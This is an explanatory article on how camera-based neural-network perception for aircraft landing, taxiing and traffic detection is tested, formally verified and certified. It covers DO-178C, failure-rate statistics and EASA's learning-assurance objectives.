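# Formal verification of camera-based perception in autonomous aircraft, and what certification requires

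## What the camera systems do and how aircraft software is approved

Camera-based perception systems use onboard cameras, and software that interprets their images, to determine where an aircraft is and what surrounds it. The software today is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers want these networks to find runways, measure the aircraft's position, keep it on the centreline while it taxis, and spot obstacles or other traffic. Before an airline can rely on one, an airworthiness authority must accept evidence that it is safe. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. Developers could offer formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set,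 as one kind of evidence.

### Four tasks for a camera

Autopilots already land airliners, mostly by following the Instrument Landing System (ILS), a pair of radio beams sent up the approach path by antennas near the runway. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Airbus and several French partners, gives reasons for wanting an alternative. Automatic ILS landings reduce the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, and the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, so crews land this way only in bad weather. The paper also considers future airliners with one pilot, who may not manage every task in the final minutes of a flight alone.

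For small aircraft, the case for camera-based landing rests more on accidents. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report by the Swiss company Daedalean for the FAA, cites a figure of 41% for the share of small non-commercial aeroplane accidents that happen during landing. A camera does not need ILS antennas or satellites, and the report adds that satellite navigation, the usual alternative to ILS, is open to jamming, spoofing and outages.

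The first task is to find the runway in the image during the approach. The second is to estimate the pose, which is the position and orientation of the camera or aircraft relative to the runway. A pose consists of six numbers, three for position and three for the angles of pitch, roll and yaw.

The third task, taxiing, begins after touchdown. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) studies Boeing's TaxiNet, which uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network turns each image into two numbers. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its nose and that line. A handwritten controller converts these numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

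The fourth task is detecting objects. On the ground, this can mean classifying what the camera picks up near the aircraft. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) studies an Airbus prototype that assigns a small image to one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person, or nothing of interest. In the air, it means detecting other traffic, including aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The trade magazine Vertical lists both this function and wire detection among Daedalean's products.

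### One landing image, from camera to guidance

Landing combines the first two tasks, and most projects use a similar processing chain for it. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage design, taken from Daedalean, in which a detector runs first, a second step marks features of the runway, and a third calculates pose.

A sample scenario in LARD 2.0 uses images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with a 60-degree field of view. In such an image, a runway 45 m wide is about seven pixels across when the aircraft is 6 km away. The detector, a neural network, draws a box around every candidate runway and gives each box a confidence score. If the highest score passes a threshold, the software crops the image to that box. A second network then marks the runway's four corners in the crop. Some designs merge the two networks into one.

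No learning is necessary from there on. The developer already has the surveyed coordinates of the real corners, so a solver can search for the position p and orientation R at which those corners, projected through a model of the camera, would fall closest to the pixels that the network marked:

minimise over p and R: Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − project(ξᵢ; p, R)‖²

Here yᵢ is the marked pixel position of corner i and ξᵢ its surveyed position in three dimensions. Engineers call this the Perspective-n-Point problem, or PnP. Four corners supply eight image coordinates for six unknowns, so there is little redundancy to compensate for an error in one corner. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* that at low altitude the solution becomes sensitive to small errors in the corner positions.

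In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Airbus researchers Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested how much the corners matter by running a standard solver on 1,000 synthetic landing images. The median position error was 2.2% (about 70 m) with the true corners and 5.9% (about 201 m) with the corners their network predicted. They used an off-the-shelf network design and processed each image separately, so these are research baseline results. A product would have a further stage to steady the estimate.

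That stage is a filter, usually a Kalman filter, which predicts the aircraft's next position from its last estimated motion and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The filter assumes that measurement errors follow a bell curve of known width, which is one reason Valentin and colleagues trained their network to output an uncertainty with each corner.

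The last step is guidance. Daedalean's system computes the aircraft's vertical and lateral distance from the chosen glide slope (the straight descent path to the runway, typically about three degrees steep), which is the same kind of information an ILS receiver supplies. Its outputs also carry uncertainties and validity flags, and a separate function checks whether the incoming image resembles the conditions for which the performance figures hold.

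### The operational design domain and the LARD images

Those conditions need to be written down. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which the developer intends a learned component to work, such as weather, light, distance, angles and runways. It determines what the evidence has to cover. A test result or proof obtained inside the ODD is no evidence that the component will work during a landing outside it.

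The best-documented public example comes from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a dataset that many studies in this field use. Ducoffe and colleagues released it in 2023 because they knew of no open collection of runway images from a landing aircraft's viewpoint. They defined a cone of plausible approach positions, then rendered images from inside it with Google Earth Studio. The training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways and only 103 real images, which the team took from landing videos and labelled by hand.

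The second version, by Bougacha and colleagues, has about 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports. The first version covered one runway at a time, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic. In the new ODD, the aircraft is between 6,000 m and 280 m from the landing threshold, within 3 degrees of the centreline on either side, and on a descent path between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The permitted roll narrows from 30 degrees either way beyond 4,500 m to 10 degrees within the last 2,500 m. The ODD assumes clear weather and daylight, and every runway must have the "piano", the row of white stripes at its threshold.

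The images in the second version of LARD all come from five virtual globes and flight simulators. A detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average result. The experiments did not measure performance on images from real approaches, which could differ from all five sources, so results on LARD do not establish how well a detector would work in flight.

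### Who has built such systems

Airbus ran the largest early programme, Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL). When it ended in June 2020, Airbus reported more than 500 test flights in *Airbus concludes ATTOL with fully autonomous flight tests* (Airbus, 2020). About 450 of them collected video, and six tested the autonomous functions, with five take-offs and landings on each. Elboher and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, put the number of flights instrumented for video at 400. Airbus has since used the recordings to develop other vision functions, including the object classifier for taxiing. That classifier is a prototype, and its developers state that it will not go into Airbus products in its present form. Airbus researchers were still publishing on vision-based landing in August 2026 (Theau and Ducoffe).

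Daedalean tested its landing system in Florida in March 2021, flying eighteen approaches over two flights with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues judged that the system performed well and that they understood the failures, though eighteen approaches provide very little evidence about rare events. Destinus, a European developer of flight technology, has since bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs, according to ASDNews (2025). Civil work is to continue, and Destinus plans to speed up military uses such as navigation without satellites.

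Joby Aviation, a Californian maker of electric air taxis, bought the autonomy developer Xwing in 2024. Xwing's system, Superpilot, uses machine learning to process images and to detect and avoid traffic, according to FLYING's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing*. Superpilot now flies a converted Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aeroplane. Joby's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) claims more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours by September 2026. A pilot on the ground is in command throughout, and some operations also have a monitoring pilot on board. Joby does not say how many of the landings depended on cameras, and a photo caption in Edwards Air Force Base's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* mentions only "onboard sensors and external imagery" for landings at unfamiliar airfields.

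### Networks, tests and proofs

A neural network consists of layers of nodes, each holding a number. The first layer holds the pixel values of the image. Each node in a later layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by its own weights, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives the answer, for example four scores for a classifier with four classes, or the two errors that a taxiing aircraft has to correct. Training adjusts the weights and biases, over many labelled images, until the answers match the labels well enough. Airbus's object classifier has roughly 8,000 ReLU nodes. A taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*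 (2020) has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable numbers.

Engineers test a network by running it on chosen images and comparing each answer with the correct one. Elboher and colleagues tested the classifier this way on 1,342 images, and it was right on 85.3% of them. Its input is a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 possible shades per pixel, so there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any test set. A correct answer on one image also does not guarantee a correct answer on a slightly darker copy of it.

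In formal verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and an outcome that must not occur. For instance, the set might be every version of one image whose brightness differs from the original by up to 10%, and the outcome might be that the network no longer recognises a vehicle. A program called a verifier then tries to determine whether any input in the set leads to that outcome. It may prove that none does, find one that does (a counterexample), or stop without an answer, usually because it runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody thought of trying, but no inputs outside it.

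### How conventional aircraft software gets approved

Approval starts from the aircraft and works down to the code. Engineers list each function and ask what would happen if it stopped working or gave wrong output, with and without a warning to the crew. For Daedalean's landing system, Balduzzi and colleagues analysed in detail the loss of guidance and wrong guidance during landing, both without any indication. The severity of a failure depends on how the system is used as much as on the software. Their report therefore considers both pilot assistance and full autonomy, because a pilot who is watching the runway may catch an error that an autopilot would follow.

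Each failure condition goes into one of five severity categories. For large aeroplanes, FAA and EASA guidance sets maximum probabilities per flight hour for these categories. The category also determines an item's design assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour that aviation standards demand of it.

| Category | Typical effect | Probability target per flight hour | DAL | Code that the tests must exercise |
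|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | below 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement, every decision, every condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, large loss of safety margin | below 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and decision |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | below 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
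| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or more work for the crew | below 10⁻³ | D | No requirement |
| No safety effect | None | none | E | No requirement |

The probabilities apply to the failure condition as a whole. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a sensor will break, but software does not wear out, and its faults are design mistakes triggered by particular inputs. Testing could not demonstrate the strictest figure either, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. Aviation standards therefore assign no failure rate to code. Instead, they prescribe how carefully a team must develop and check it, depending on its DAL.

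DO-178C covers the details for airborne software. The American body RTCA published the standard in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued it as ED-12C. Both the FAA and EASA recognise it as a means of compliance, which is an accepted method of showing that a requirement is met. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D.

Most of these objectives concern a chain of documents. The team breaks the system requirements down into high-level software requirements, refines those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and writes the code. It then derives tests from the requirements and runs them on the compiled program. Every link has to be traceable in both directions, so that an inspector can pick a line of code and find the requirement behind it, or pick a requirement and find its code and tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it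 will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* calls this level of documentation and verification the foundation of software certification in aviation. The evidence also has to show safe behaviour when equipment fails, inputs are invalid or sensor data is degraded.

Structural coverage analysis checks the tests themselves. While the requirement-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. If some part never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Level A adds a demanding criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a line that displays guidance only if a runway is locked and the image is valid, this takes three cases: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

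DO-333, the formal methods supplement that RTCA issued together with DO-178C, already allows an applicant to use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests of ordinary software. The applicant must use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and a method that never reports a false property as true, and must justify every assumption. This process depends on code having been written to meet requirements, but a trained network's weights come from its training data and do not trace to any requirement.

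## Why network size and sensitivity to small image changes obstruct approval

A neural network contains too many parameters for anyone to interpret, so the documents and coverage measurements normally used for certification reveal little about its behaviour. A small change in the image can also change the network's output, so a correct output for one image is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

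### Weights without requirements

A neural network's code is short, and a programmer can write and review it in the usual way, but what the network does with an image depends on its weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map weights to specific functions, and conclude that an applicant cannot achieve DO-178C's traceability objectives for a trained model. For example, a taxiing network with two million weights has no weight for the centreline that an inspector could look up.

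Displaying parts of a network as pictures only slightly helps engineers understand it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) reviewed such methods in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by EASA and Daedalean. Many image networks slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Engineers can check pictures of the first layer's filters for noisy patterns, which may mean that training stopped too early. Deeper layers usually have more filters, each with many more channels, so people can no longer make sense of the pictures.

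DO-178C might allow a network's weights to be approved as parameter data items, which are files, such as databases and configuration tables, that influence a program without changing its code. But the applicant would then have to verify all behaviour that results from the weights, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large model.

Structural coverage fails for a related reason. A neural network runs nearly the same instructions for every image, whereas ordinary software takes different branches for different inputs. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. An applicant could therefore report full statement coverage after testing one image and still know almost nothing about how the network behaves on others.

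Modified condition/decision coverage, the level A criterion, does no better. According to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), full coverage is trivial for networks with the activation function tanh and intractable for those with ReLU. Tanh is a smooth curve without branches, so it has no decisions to cover. A ReLU unit does contain a decision, because it is on when its input sum is positive and off otherwise. A network of n such units therefore has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. The Airbus object classifier is tiny by current standards, yet its roughly 8,000 units allow up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

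These patterns are the closest thing a network has to paths through a program. As long as the pattern stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of the pixel values. When a unit switches on or off, a different function applies. Some patterns can never occur because the units depend on one another, but testers could cover only a negligible fraction of the rest. The number of patterns is also a major reason proofs about networks take so much computing.

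Researchers have tried to adapt the level A criterion to networks, for example by looking for tests that show each unit responding independently to units in the layer before it. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* is sceptical of this approach. Programmers give each condition in ordinary code a meaning, such as "the image is valid", but nobody assigns a meaning to an individual unit. It's therefore unclear what an engineer learns by exercising all of them.

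### No complete description of a runway

Even with perfect traceability, engineers would lack low-level requirements to trace the network to. "Detect every runway within the operational design domain" is an acceptable high-level requirement, but they cannot refine it into low-level ones because no one can say which arrangements of pixels are a runway. A rule about white stripes and two converging edges would have to account for rubber deposits, patches of snow, low sun and straight roads near the airport. Engineers train a network largely because they cannot write down all of these rules.

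*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about learned functions in general, and adds that without a full specification and traceability, an applicant cannot guarantee that the component has no unintended behaviour. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training instead of from statements about what the software "shall" do, so the labelled images take the place of detailed requirements.

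Testing a network on sample images is a poor substitute for verifying it, because most possible cases remain untested. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. The images a camera might take in service are a small fraction of all possible images, and Cima and colleagues point out that this fraction is difficult to characterise. A developer can list airports, times of day and distances, but the list may omit a visual feature that matters.

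A Daedalean network for detecting aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Cima and colleagues trace the error to training images of the Robinson R66, a light helicopter whose rotor sits on a tapering pylon with roughly the outline of a cone. They describe the network as making this error consistently, so it would recur whenever a cone came into view. A review of code against requirements would have had little chance of finding the error, because neither describes the shape of a pylon. Mistaking a cone for a helicopter produces a false alarm. They warn that the opposite error, missing a real aircraft, could lead to a collision and may be harder to explain, since there is no detection to examine.

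### Small changes, invented and natural

An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. It works partly because small changes to many pixels can add up. For example, a node might add up 1,024 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights of either 0.1 or -0.1. Changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the sum by 0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by about 1. That may be enough to switch the node on or off, and later layers can amplify the difference. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 0.03.

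This is why an adversarial input can be much more damaging than random noise of the same strength, and why larger images give an attacker more pixels to alter. In flight, an attacker would have to get the alteration into the camera's view or its data, which is mainly a security problem. Natural changes, however, affect every flight. Elboher and colleagues list thermal and impulse noise in the sensor, noise in its electronics, low light and the colours of the scenery. Other examples are glare, shadows, worn markings and blur from vibration. Many of these changes shift large groups of neighbouring pixels together, unlike random noise.

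Processing can't always undo such changes. Software can brighten a dark image to match the average brightness of a normal one, but Cima and colleagues note that the result may contain less information than a picture taken in good light. Distance can also reduce the information an image contains about an object. In one of their examples, a helicopter occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image.

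Ordinary conditions can badly degrade the performance of Boeing's TaxiNet, a neural-network taxiing system. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, which varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centreline, the paper relaxes Boeing's requirement, giving the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the line and requiring it to stay there afterwards. The aircraft met this relaxed requirement in only 55.2% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

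The team then looked for causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. Around 1,450 m along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings, the aircraft veered off. Performance also fluctuated on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved through the picture. The fluctuations disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. To find the faulty component, they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. Every run now met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

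Retraining on a wider range of conditions helped a great deal. The better of two new versions met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, though it still failed at the intersection. These were simulations of an experimental system, and starting 8 m off the line is a harsh test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a finished product would perform. But the causes of the failures were a shadow, a crossing runway and morning light, all ordinary conditions that a finished product would also meet. A tester who only worked at noon on an unobstructed stretch of runway would have missed all of them. The team had also expected tyre marks to matter, but their effect was negligible, so engineers can't rely on intuition to choose test conditions.

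### How much failure-free testing is enough

Aviation regulators approve ordinary software without a failure rate because they trust the development process, and the record supports that trust. Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. A learned component lacks much of the evidence this process produces, so its approval depends more on measured performance. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects authorities to require numerical safety targets for learned components in addition to assurance levels.

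A failure rate needs some explanation here, because a trained network has no randomness of its own. If its weights stay fixed, the same image always produces the same answer. Pai therefore defines the probability of failure over the inputs:

P(failure) = Σ (probability of meeting input x), summed over every x that gets a wrong answer

The rate depends on both the network and its surroundings, so the same network could have a low rate at one airport and a high one at another with more shadows.

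Suppose a developer wants to demonstrate a rate below p by testing and observes no failures at all. If the true rate were p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If each flight hour counts as one trial, the formula gives the following amounts of testing for the targets for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. The last column assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

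| Target per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | One aircraft flying non-stop | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

A large test programme could meet the requirement in the table's first row before approval, but not those in the other two. The table also understates the testing needed. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and retraining produces a different network, so the developer can't simply carry over the hours flown with the old one. Even if all eighteen of Daedalean's approaches in Florida had been flawless, they would only have shown a failure rate below about 15% per approach.

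A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per image is a much weaker claim than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a rate of 10⁻⁵ per image means about one wrong image every hour. Counting images instead of hours would reach 300,000 in under three hours, but it would support only the weaker claim.

The images also aren't independent trials, because successive frames show the same runway in the same light through the same dirty lens. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Some errors are isolated, and changing even one pixel may correct them, so an error on one frame is little evidence of an error on the next. Others occur because the aircraft has entered conditions with little training data or a harder task, and then a whole sequence of frames is likely to be wrong. TaxiNet's errors in afternoon shadow are of this second kind. Thousands of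 frames from one approach may therefore provide little more evidence than one trial, and two approaches to the same runway on the same afternoon may provide less than two trials would. The filter that steadies the position estimate also assumes that errors are uncorrelated over time, and these runs of errors violate that assumption.

### How far the rest of the aircraft can compensate

Developers reasonably answer that the network need not achieve 10⁻⁹ alone, because a failure condition also depends on other sensors, a filter, monitors and perhaps a pilot.

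Pai's example, a system that uses a camera to warn taxiing crews about "No Entry" signs, shows how much this can help. Pilots watch for these signs anyway, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers then divide that target among the possible causes and allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. They halve this to allow for two signs on an average four-hour flight, which leaves the learned component a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. By the 3/p formula, showing that the component meets this budget takes about 15,000 independent flights without a miss, which is a lot of testing but plausibly within a developer's reach.

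Most of the reduction in failure severity comes from the pilot, and it shrinks as automation increases. Cima and colleagues analysed Daedalean's traffic detector as an aid to a pilot and as part of an autonomous aircraft. If the detector stops working without warning while another aircraft is a threat, the failure is hazardous with a pilot and catastrophic on an autonomous aircraft. A warning lowers the severity to minor when a pilot can look out of the window, but only to hazardous on an autonomous aircraft with a threat nearby.

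A second, independent sensor could take the pilot's place. As a simplified calculation, suppose a catastrophe requires two channels to fail in the same hour, and each has about a 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and testing each channel takes about 95,000 hours instead of 3 billion. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that affects both channels, the combined rate rises to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times the target.

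Redundancy replaces much of the work of measuring failure rates with the work of showing that the channels rarely fail together. Fog or low sun can affect two cameras at once, and two networks trained on the same pictures may share the same gaps. A radio aid such as ILS shares far fewer causes of failure with a camera, but landing without ILS is one of the main reasons for using a camera. Network monitors also have limits. Cima and colleagues warn that recognising an unsafe situation can be as complex as the original task, and that even a perfect monitor only reveals failures without making the network do its job. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not reduce the assurance level just because a learned component is part of a larger system.

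### What the standards bodies found missing

In spring 2021, a joint committee of the American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a comparison of existing standards with the way developers build learned systems. SAE International issued it as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE issued it as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The SAE edition covers software, hardware and system standards for airborne and ground equipment, and sets out what a new standard would need.

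In *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the trade journalist Warwick summarised the conclusion that existing standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues made the slightly narrower claim that traditional methods do not provide enough confidence on their own. On that reading, the old standards could still cover the processor, the operating system and the conventional code around the network.

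Dmitriev and colleagues note that the gap analysis does not examine the standards objective by objective. They did this for level D, the lowest level with any DO-178C objectives. They propose treating training as part of system design and giving the finished network to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so the missing traceability does not prevent compliance. They conclude that a network with fixed weights can meet every level D objective. But meeting them does not mean the network is any better understood. Level D requires less evidence because the consequences of failure are minor.

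That route is no longer available at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements begin to apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a camera system intended for that level and checks it against the objectives. Its compliance analysis describes identifying the networks' derived requirements, which arise during design rather than from a higher-level requirement, as practically infeasible. It also finds no relevant metric for how well tests cover the networks. These problems affect much of the work on aircraft vision. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw plotted published aerospace applications of AI by complexity and severity of failure, and found a cluster of computer vision systems that ranked high on both.

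## What regulators and standards bodies ask of a learned component

Inspectors can't trace a network's weights to requirements, so EASA wants applicants to provide evidence about the data and training that produced those weights, an approach it calls learning assurance. An industry committee is writing a standard that takes a similar approach. Neither is a finished route to approval, and both currently exclude the design assurance levels that an automatic landing function on an airliner would probably need.

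### How EASA arrived at learning assurance

The idea comes from *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a joint study that EASA and Daedalean completed in 2020. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* calls the result the first proposed guidelines for the safety of machine learning in aircraft. The follow-up, CoDANN II, covered interpreting networks and assessing the safety of a traffic detector.

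EASA then turned the studies into concept papers, which give applicants an early indication of what it is likely to expect. The first, from December 2021, covered systems that assist a person. Issue 02, from 2024, added systems that work in a team with a person, and its annexes include use cases based on Daedalean's landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing. EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable but not definitive. Until rules exist, it can apply these objectives to a single project through special conditions and certification review items, the documents it uses to tell an applicant what to show.

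Under Issue 02, learning assurance consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it copes with unfamiliar images and adverse conditions. Issue 02 also covers safety and security assessment, ethics and human factors. If too much risk remains, the applicant has to add another layer of protection.

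### Requirements and data for a runway detector

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA draws learning assurance as a W because the team goes down and up twice, first to train and verify a model, then to implement it in software or hardware for the aircraft and verify the result. Conventional methods still apply at the top of the W, where the team takes requirements from the wider system and finally checks that the component meets them.

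For a runway detector, the team begins by writing requirements for safety, security, function, interfaces and data recording. It also has to specify how the system will detect images from outside the operational design domain (ODD). EASA separates the whole system's operating conditions from the detector's own ODD, which can be narrower. The detector's ODD can also include properties of the camera, such as contrast or blur from vibration. The range of one parameter may depend on another, as in LARD 2.0, where the permitted range of roll narrows as the aircraft approaches the runway. Specialists then review whether the parameters and their ranges are correct and complete.

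These parameters partly replace the missing low-level requirements, because an inspector can check whether the data covers the stated distances, angles and lighting.

The team next sets requirements for the data, covering label accuracy, image resolution, protection against corruption, and a record that links each image to its source. It then divides the images into three sets, using the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure the finished model. For safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data point with the other two.

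EASA would prefer a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where real images are hard to get, for example at the edge of the flight envelope. LARD 2.0 contains only rendered images, so an applicant would also need many photographs from real approaches.

EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the images in each as one way to check whether a dataset is complete. Suppose a team splits LARD 2.0's ODD into ten bands of distance, six of lateral angle, four of descent angle and six of roll. That makes 1,440 cells, and the dataset's roughly 110,000 images would average about 76 per cell. If the team also splits pitch and yaw into six bands each, there are 51,840 cells and an average of only about two images per cell. These cells still don't account for light, surface condition or the runway's surroundings.

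Counting also can't show that the images contain every background that matters, because no one can list all the backgrounds. EASA mentions statistical tests for simple properties such as brightness, and methods that compress images into a few dimensions so that engineers can look for gaps. The agency cites the European research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) and accepts that assessing completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, a good deal of expert judgement. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a dataset is good enough.

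### Training the model and verifying it

Before training begins, the team documents the network's architecture, the measure of error that training will minimise, how it will set the initial weights, and the performance it expects on each dataset. EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service.

The applicant must also provide a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the detector could perform on new images than on the images used in development. EASA gives a classic example:

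gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit. If a runway detector has two million weights and d is set to two million, which is probably too low, guaranteeing a gap below five percentage points would take roughly seven billion independent training images.

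EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It allows bounds based on the test set instead, which do not depend on the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 independent test images are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no more than five percentage points above the measured one. That margin is very wide for a component whose failures must be rare, and narrowing it takes many more images.

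The team must record how the error falls during training and show that it can reproduce the process. It must also assess any later change that affects the model's behaviour, such as pruning (removing weights that contribute little) or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits).

The team then measures the detector's performance on the test set and passes the result to the safety assessment. If the result is poor and the team retrains the detector, it may need a new test set, because it has used the old one to improve the detector.

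EASA also asks whether training would produce a similar detector if some images changed, some labels were wrong or the weights started from different random values. The applicant must check, across the whole ODD, whether the trained detector's answer remains stable when the camera image fluctuates slightly, for example because of sensor noise.

The paper uses "robustness" more narrowly, for behavior under adverse conditions. For a runway detector, the tests would include snow and fog, images from outside the ODD, and images designed to mislead the network. EASA calls formal methods promising here but notes that they have so far been limited to local evaluations.

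Many developers start with a vision network that already recognises everyday objects and retrain it for their own task. EASA permits this but expects the applicant to analyse the original model and deactivate functions that the aircraft does not need. The rest of the process still applies, including almost all of the work on data and verification.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

Before a trained model can run on the aircraft, the team removes the parts needed only for training, converts the model to a format that the onboard processor can use, and may change the arithmetic to make it faster. The team sets tolerances for how far the converted model's outputs may differ from those of the original. The software needs limits on memory use and worst-case execution time, since a runway position that arrives late may be useless.

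Existing standards cover most of this work. EASA expects ordinary software assurance to apply to the program and ordinary hardware assurance to many types of chip. But it says graphics processors will need specific guidance, because their internal operations can interfere with one another in complex ways and their timing can vary.

The team then runs the converted detector on the test images again, repeats the stability and robustness checks, and must explain any differences from the earlier test results. Integration tests follow in two environments, first with the component running on its target processor, and second with it connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the actual camera. Only the second would reveal, for example, that the camera's automatic exposure makes its pictures darker than the training images.

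Finally, the team checks the verification itself by confirming that the tests covered all the requirements, that the test set covered the whole ODD, and that the performance evaluation included every pair of ODD parameters. Testing pairs can still miss a problem that depends on three conditions at once. The shadow that disturbed Boeing's TaxiNet is a possible example, because it appears in the camera image only with certain combinations of sun position, cloud and aircraft heading.

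Approval for one airport may not extend to another. EASA treats a move to a new airport as a change of installation, and if the operational design domain changes with it, the applicant has to collect and label new data and meet most of the training and verification objectives again. The applicant can reuse the architecture and the planned learning process.

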